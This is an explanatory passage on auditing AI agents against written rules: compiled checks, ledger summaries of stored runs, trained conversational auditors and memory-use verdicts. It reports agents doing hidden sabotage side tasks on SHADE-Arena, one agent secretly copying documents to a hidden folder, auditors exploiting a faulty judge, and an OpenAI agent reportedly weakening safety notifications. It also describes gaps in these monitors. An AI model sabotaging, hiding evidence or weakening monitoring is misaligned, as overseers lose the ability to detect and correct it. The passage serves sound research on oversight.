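Some rules depend on what the code is for. The Visual Studio Code file, for example, forbids one component from using another's storage keys just to change that other component. A program can find where the code reads a key, but it can't easily tell which component owns the key or why the code needs it. ContextCov sends such rules to an LLM judge, which can only issue a warning. Checks of this kind made up 93 of its 788. Using a judge reintroduces the uncertainty found in any rule that requires judgement, such as the reflection agent's instruction to be gently challenging.

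An ambiguous rule can be compiled into a check, but the check may enforce something the rule's author never meant. ContextCov deliberately chooses the strict reading. It turns "Use pnpm" into a block on three competing tools everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a wrong block at least prompts the developer to clarify the rule, whereas a missed violation goes unnoticed. That is reasonable if a developer sees the block. But Codex also chose a strict reading of Dhuri's rule, and a check built the same way might have required an idempotency key on every route and led all four agents to fail the hidden tests.

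A developer should therefore test each check on examples before relying on it. For the compile rule, these could include the forbidden command, a permitted `npm` command and a different command that does the same compilation. Choosing the examples requires the developer to decide what the rule covers, and the same examples can be used to test the check again if someone later rewrites it.

### Rules that the code already breaks

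Sharma ran the checks on the 12 projects' code before any agent had changed it and found 5,435 possible violations. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied how common such mismatches between instructions and code are. They collected 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects and compared two kinds of statement in them with the code.

The first kind of statement names a file or folder, such as "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of about 41,000 such statements were wrong, similar to the rate in README files, which projects write for people.

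The second kind restricts which parts of a project may import others or use an outside library. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences of this kind but could translate only about half into rules a program could check, which gave them 184 rules. They then tested each rule against the code as it was on the day someone added the rule.

Of the 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when their authors wrote them. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so the violations didn't come from agents gradually drifting away from the rules. Some authors were clearly describing a goal. One project told agents not to import a user-interface library because the team was removing it. The code contained 132 such imports at the time and 74 by the end of the study. Another project banned a data-handling library from its business code, which imported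 it 107 times both on the day of the ban and at the end of the study.

The program's checks were often wrong. It flagged 51 rules as broken, but human reviewers rejected 18 of those findings, mostly because the translated version of the rule misstated the original sentence or left out an exception. The program also missed violations. In a sample of 40 rules that it had found intact, 5 were broken. If that share holds for the rest, about a quarter of all the rules may have been broken rather than 18%, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

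The ban on the data-handling library conflicts with the existing code, but someone has to compare the two to notice. The same was true of the STYLE.md file in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, where the agents followed the document over the code. An agent here might therefore avoid the library in new code even though the surrounding code uses it. The team would want that if it is replacing the library, but not if the rule is a mistake.

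The auditor can't tell from the code which of these is true, so they have to ask the team. If the rule is wrong, the team should correct it. If it describes a goal, Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The team can then apply a compiled check to new changes only, which ContextCov allows, so an agent doesn't have to repair 107 old imports before finishing an unrelated task.

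The best time to make this comparison is when someone adds the rule. Ghimire and Damian's program flagged 55 rules, 51 of them on the first day and only 4 later. But most projects had been using their instruction files for only a few months, so more rules may fall out of date as the code changes.

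## Checking stored agent runs against a written rule

ContextCov's checks run while the agent works, so the rule has to exist before the run starts. But a company may write a rule after an incident and want to know whether its agents had already broken it. A language model could read every run record, but a long record contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the model would have to reread every record for each new rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that reduces this computation by reading each record only once.

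### Writing the ledger

In this method, a language model called the writer turns each run record into a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The writer isn't told which rules will be checked later, and its instructions forbid judgements. To check a new rule, a second model, the reader, receives the rule and the ledger but not the original record. It returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

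The researchers compared two forms of ledger. A structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including one for actions that changed something and one for the user's explicit constraints. A narrative ledger is chronological prose of about 1,100 tokens that describes each action with its recipients, amounts and results. Among 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative ledgers included that detail beside the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for structured ledgers by the same writer. One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and omitted an amount that would be needed to check a spending rule.

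Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, both wrote the narrative ledgers and read them to reach verdicts. The researchers compared these verdicts with those that the same model and a 31-billion-parameter version reached by rereading the full records.

### A rule about unmentioned recipients

One of the rules forbids an agent from emailing any address that doesn't appear in the user's messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget to dana@example.com, and the agent also copies lee@example.net. The ledger has to contain the addresses the agent used and the one the user gave, so that the reader can compare them.

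The researchers checked this rule on 300 runs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage. In half of these runs, the agent had completed a hidden side task as well as its assigned one. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing the addresses in the records, and found that 93 runs broke the rule.

| Method | AUC | Violations missed, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 12B model reading the ledger | 0.840 | 20 |
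| 12B model rereading the record | 0.591 | 6 |
| 31B model rereading the record | 0.630 | 69 |

AUC is the probability that a random run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a random run that didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 12B model missed the fewest violations when it reread the records, but only because it flagged 285 of the 300 runs, 198 of them wrongly. Its precision was 31%, the same as if it had flagged every run.

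Only 122 runs used a tool for sending email, so a reader could score fairly well just by noticing whether the agent sent anything. But among those runs, the ledger's AUC was 0.205 higher than that of 12B rereading. A better ledger would not prevent all of the ledger reader's mistakes, because in three of five missed violations that the researchers examined, the ledger already contained the relevant addresses.

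### Deciding what the rule covers

Some apparent false alarms come from the rule's wording. If a user writes "email Anna" and the agent looks up her address, the agent breaks the rule as written because the address never appeared in the user's messages. But the rule's author may have wanted to prevent only emails to people the user hadn't mentioned.

Some tools let the agent email a contact by name, so the record of the sent email contains no address. The labelling program compares addresses, so it labelled these runs compliant. For every method, these runs were the most confident false alarms. A reader that flagged one may have followed what happened correctly but interpreted the rule differently from the program.

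Nagarajan and colleagues dropped two other rules because they couldn't settle what the rules covered. One forbade changing a reservation that the user had not named. Their program required the user to give the exact six-character booking code, but people usually describe the trip instead. The other forbade booking a flight that used an airport the user had not named, and the program counted a flight from JFK as a violation when the user had said "New York". A more accurate reader couldn't have fixed either problem, because the rule's author had not decided what counted as naming something.

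Agents can also misjudge an instruction's scope. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering automatic safety notifications, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An auditor should therefore settle such cases with the rule's author before counting violations. If the author can't decide immediately, a ledger makes it easy to check the runs under each reading. The researchers tested 50 pairs of rules in which a small edit reversed the correct verdict, for example by changing which email domains the agent could use. The ledger reader judged both versions correctly for 88% of pairs, compared with 60% for the 12B model and 92% for the 31B model when they reread the records.

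### What the ledger saves

If writing a ledger takes W tokens, one check against it takes r tokens, and one check by rereading takes R tokens, then checking k rules separately takes W + kr tokens with a ledger and kR without one. The ledger therefore uses fewer tokens once k > W / (R − r).

For the SHADE-Arena runs, W is about 31,900, r about 2,100 and R about 30,100. The ratio is 1.14, so the ledger saves tokens from the second rule onwards. Checking eight rules takes 48,800 tokens per run with a ledger and 240,400 by rereading. The ledger saves less on shorter runs. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, checking seven rules takes 13,700 tokens with a ledger and 29,700 without one.

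The saving depends on rules arriving one at a time. When the researchers put ten rules into a single request, rereading the runs cost about the same as using ledgers and was about as accurate. A company that already has all its rules could therefore check them together without a ledger.

### Accuracy on other rules

The benchmark contains 900 runs, 300 each from SHADE-Arena, τ-bench and τ²-bench. In τ²-bench, the user of a telecom service can also operate tools. Some rules forbid a single action, such as cancelling a reservation. Reworded versions leave out the tool names. Combined rules depend on several facts, as the recipient rule does. The table gives average AUCs, including those from two later tests in which the ledgers did badly.

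| Rules | Ledger, 12B | Rereading, 12B | Rereading, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench, combined | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
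| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Content of messages | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.646 |

In the first eight rows, the ledger did at least as well as the same model rereading the run, and its advantage was statistically significant in four. Much of that advantage may come from organising the facts before judging them. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions before giving a verdict, the researchers no longer found a significant difference after excluding checks that ran out of space. But for every SHADE-Arena rule, the model then had to read 30,000 tokens and make a new list.

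If the log stores the details of each tool call, a script can extract them without a language model. The script's list did better than the ledger on τ-bench's single-action rules, with an AUC of 0.963, although the script could read some tool calls that the writer never received. On the combined rules, the list scored 0.496, about chance. It omits the user's messages, so it can't show whether an action matched the request.

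### Facts that the ledger leaves out

The ledgers did worst where the evidence was in long outputs or in the text of messages. In the computer-use runs, most of the record was file contents and command output. One agent set up a command that secretly copied documents to a hidden folder, and the ledger didn't mention it. The researchers examined 20 attacks that rereading caught but a reader using a structured ledger missed. The ledger lacked the evidence in eight of these cases and contained it in six.

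Another rule forbade sending someone's private information to anybody else. With narrative ledgers, the reader gave the lowest suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that broke this rule. A ledger that records only that the agent emailed a clinic doesn't show whether the message contained a patient's phone number.

The ledgers also caused false alarms when they didn't record who had acted. One τ²-bench rule forbade the agent to turn on roaming, but users could turn it on themselves. In 14 compliant runs, the ledger recorded the user's action but not who took it, and the reader wrongly flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 compliant runs.

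Giving the reader the full action log along with the ledger raised the AUC for computer use from 0.770 to 0.878, but lowered it for SHADE-Arena's combined rules from 0.777 to 0.691. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and having a person read them before any serious decision. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer.

The researchers also removed system prompts from the records before writing the ledgers, so a ledger can show that an agent emailed a stranger but not whether its instructions forbade this. Checking that would require a separate log of the instructions in force.

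### Searching for breaches through conversation

Stored runs contain only the situations that happened to arise. If no customer ever asked to book for a large group, the records can't show whether the agent enforces a passenger limit. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to create such situations by talking to an agent as a customer would.

The target was a flight-booking assistant with eight tools and 20 rules, running on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The auditor was a smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It saw only the assistant's replies, without the system prompt, the database or the tool calls. During training, programs and an LLM judge checked the full record of each conversation against the rules. The auditor received a single number as its reward, based on four things:

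- Violations: a rule's first violation in a conversation earns full credit, weighted by severity. The second earns half and later ones nothing.
- Progress: the auditor earns credit for reaching new stages, such as a flight search or a booking.
- Novelty: violations that training has rarely produced earn more.
- Plausibility: messages that don't resemble a customer's, such as long formatted reports, lose credit.

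Reduced credit for repeats matters because an auditor could otherwise earn a high score by exposing the same easy fault again and again.

One breach was visible only in the record of tool calls, so a customer would not have seen it. The auditor asked for a flight to an airport without giving a departure city. The assistant asked for the city, but it also ran a search without that required field. An outsider could use a trained auditor on someone else's assistant, but would need the record of tool calls to confirm a breach like this.

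Mishra and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the 20 rules that the assistant broke at least once in 50 conversations. The assistant broke one rule (5%) in untrained random scenarios, seven (35%) with an untrained 30-billion-parameter auditor, and twelve (60%) with the best trained auditors.

The judge was unreliable on the four rules it assessed. It agreed with two human annotators on only 39.6% of 208 cases, and the auditors learned to exploit its errors during training. In one training run, the number of times the judge reported that the assistant had failed to ask for confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a program confirmed none of these reports. When programs replaced the judge, the trained auditors' coverage fell to 55%, while the untrained 30B auditor's stayed at 35%.

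A scripted set of conversations also reached this coverage, without training, when an expert supplied what would trigger each rule. A 30B model that simply played a cooperative customer reached 60%, partly because it completed bookings, which exposed a rule about disclosing fares. An operator who knows the rules should probably try these simpler tests too.

The trained auditors rarely got past searching for flights. In one set of 50 conversations, the assistant made 461 searches, three bookings and no cancellations. In a conversation about a group of eight, the assistant never tried to book, so the passenger limit was never tested. The conversations therefore provide little evidence about whether the assistant follows the remaining rules, and none about how it handles cancellations. Even three compliant bookings would be weak evidence, because an assistant that broke a rule in 63% of bookings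 would still complete three without a breach about 5% of the time.

### Whether the rule caused the behaviour

Compliance with a rule isn't evidence that the rule guided the agent. For example, the researchers wrote the recipient rule after the 300 SHADE-Arena runs had finished, so it couldn't have influenced them, yet 207 of the runs complied with it. In 178 of those 207, the agent never used a tool for sending email.

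Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *MemoSync*, a system that distinguishes some of these cases for a coding agent's memories. They had interviewed 12 developers, 11 of whom said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. After each turn, MemoSync gives every memory in the agent's context one of four verdicts. The table shows these verdicts for a rule that an online shop must store prices as whole cents. The first two examples are from the paper, and the others are invented.

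| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the rule | It records a $12.50 order as 12.5 |
| Shaped | The rule changed what the agent did | It records the order as 1250 after the developer enforces the rule |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn required the rule | It changes the colour of a button |
| No visible effect | Nothing in the turn shows that the rule made a difference | It reuses a payment function that already stores cents |

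A report that lists only violations would not distinguish between the last three. A developer who wants to shorten a rules file needs that distinction, because a rule that often shapes the work is worth keeping and one with no visible effect might be unnecessary.

MemoSync also labels the source of each verdict. A verdict is self-reported if it relies on the agent's own citations of its memories, and audit-found if it comes from a separate branch of the conversation that reviews the whole turn afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the agent cites a rule that it must recalculate order totals from stored prices, but says in the same sentence that it is taking the total from the customer's request. The citation shows that the agent had connected the rule with the task, even though it then broke the rule. The audit can also catch violations the agent never mentioned, but it runs on the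 same coding agent and shares the session's context, so it might repeat the agent's misreading of a rule.

In a study with 132 participants, MemoSync helped people judge whether the agent had applied their memories. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from those of an LLM evaluator by an average of 0.19 points, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for two simpler memory systems. The evaluator agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the four verdicts in MemoSync's own audit, because the evaluator was separate from it. The evaluator also checked only whether the finished code matched the memory, which doesn't show whether the memory caused the match.

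Saying a rule "shaped" a run is a claim about what would have happened without the rule, and one record can't show that. Stripe, the payment service in the example, takes amounts in cents, so an agent might write 1250 even without the rule. Running the agent without the rule (an ablation) would show how often it does. Suppose the agent complies in 95% of runs with the rule and 80% without it. If the rule never makes compliance worse, it caused the compliance in 15 of every 95 compliant runs, but we can't tell from the records which 15.

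An agent's explanation is some evidence of whether it considered the rule. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that traded with simulated money for about 30 days under a set of ranked rules. The models had to state which rules they had checked and how any conflicts affected their decision. A program scored whether each decision complied, and an LLM judge scored the reasoning about the rules.

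Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.872 for compliance and 0.882 for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost as high for compliance, at 0.847, but only 0.623 for reasoning. Many of its compliant decisions contained little explicit checking, and some relied on incorrect figures for what it owned. Such errors could lead it to break the rule in cases where the correct figures matter. The reasoning score is also imperfect, because a model may check a rule without writing much about it, or write a convincing explanation that played no part in its decision.

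An agent can also try to follow a rule and still break it. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often exceeded the limit on how much of the portfolio could be in one asset. Zhao and colleagues found that the models had often considered the limit but miscalculated what their holdings would be after the trade. Rewording the rule would probably not help much with that error. A tool that calculates the new holdings before the agent places an order would be a better fix.
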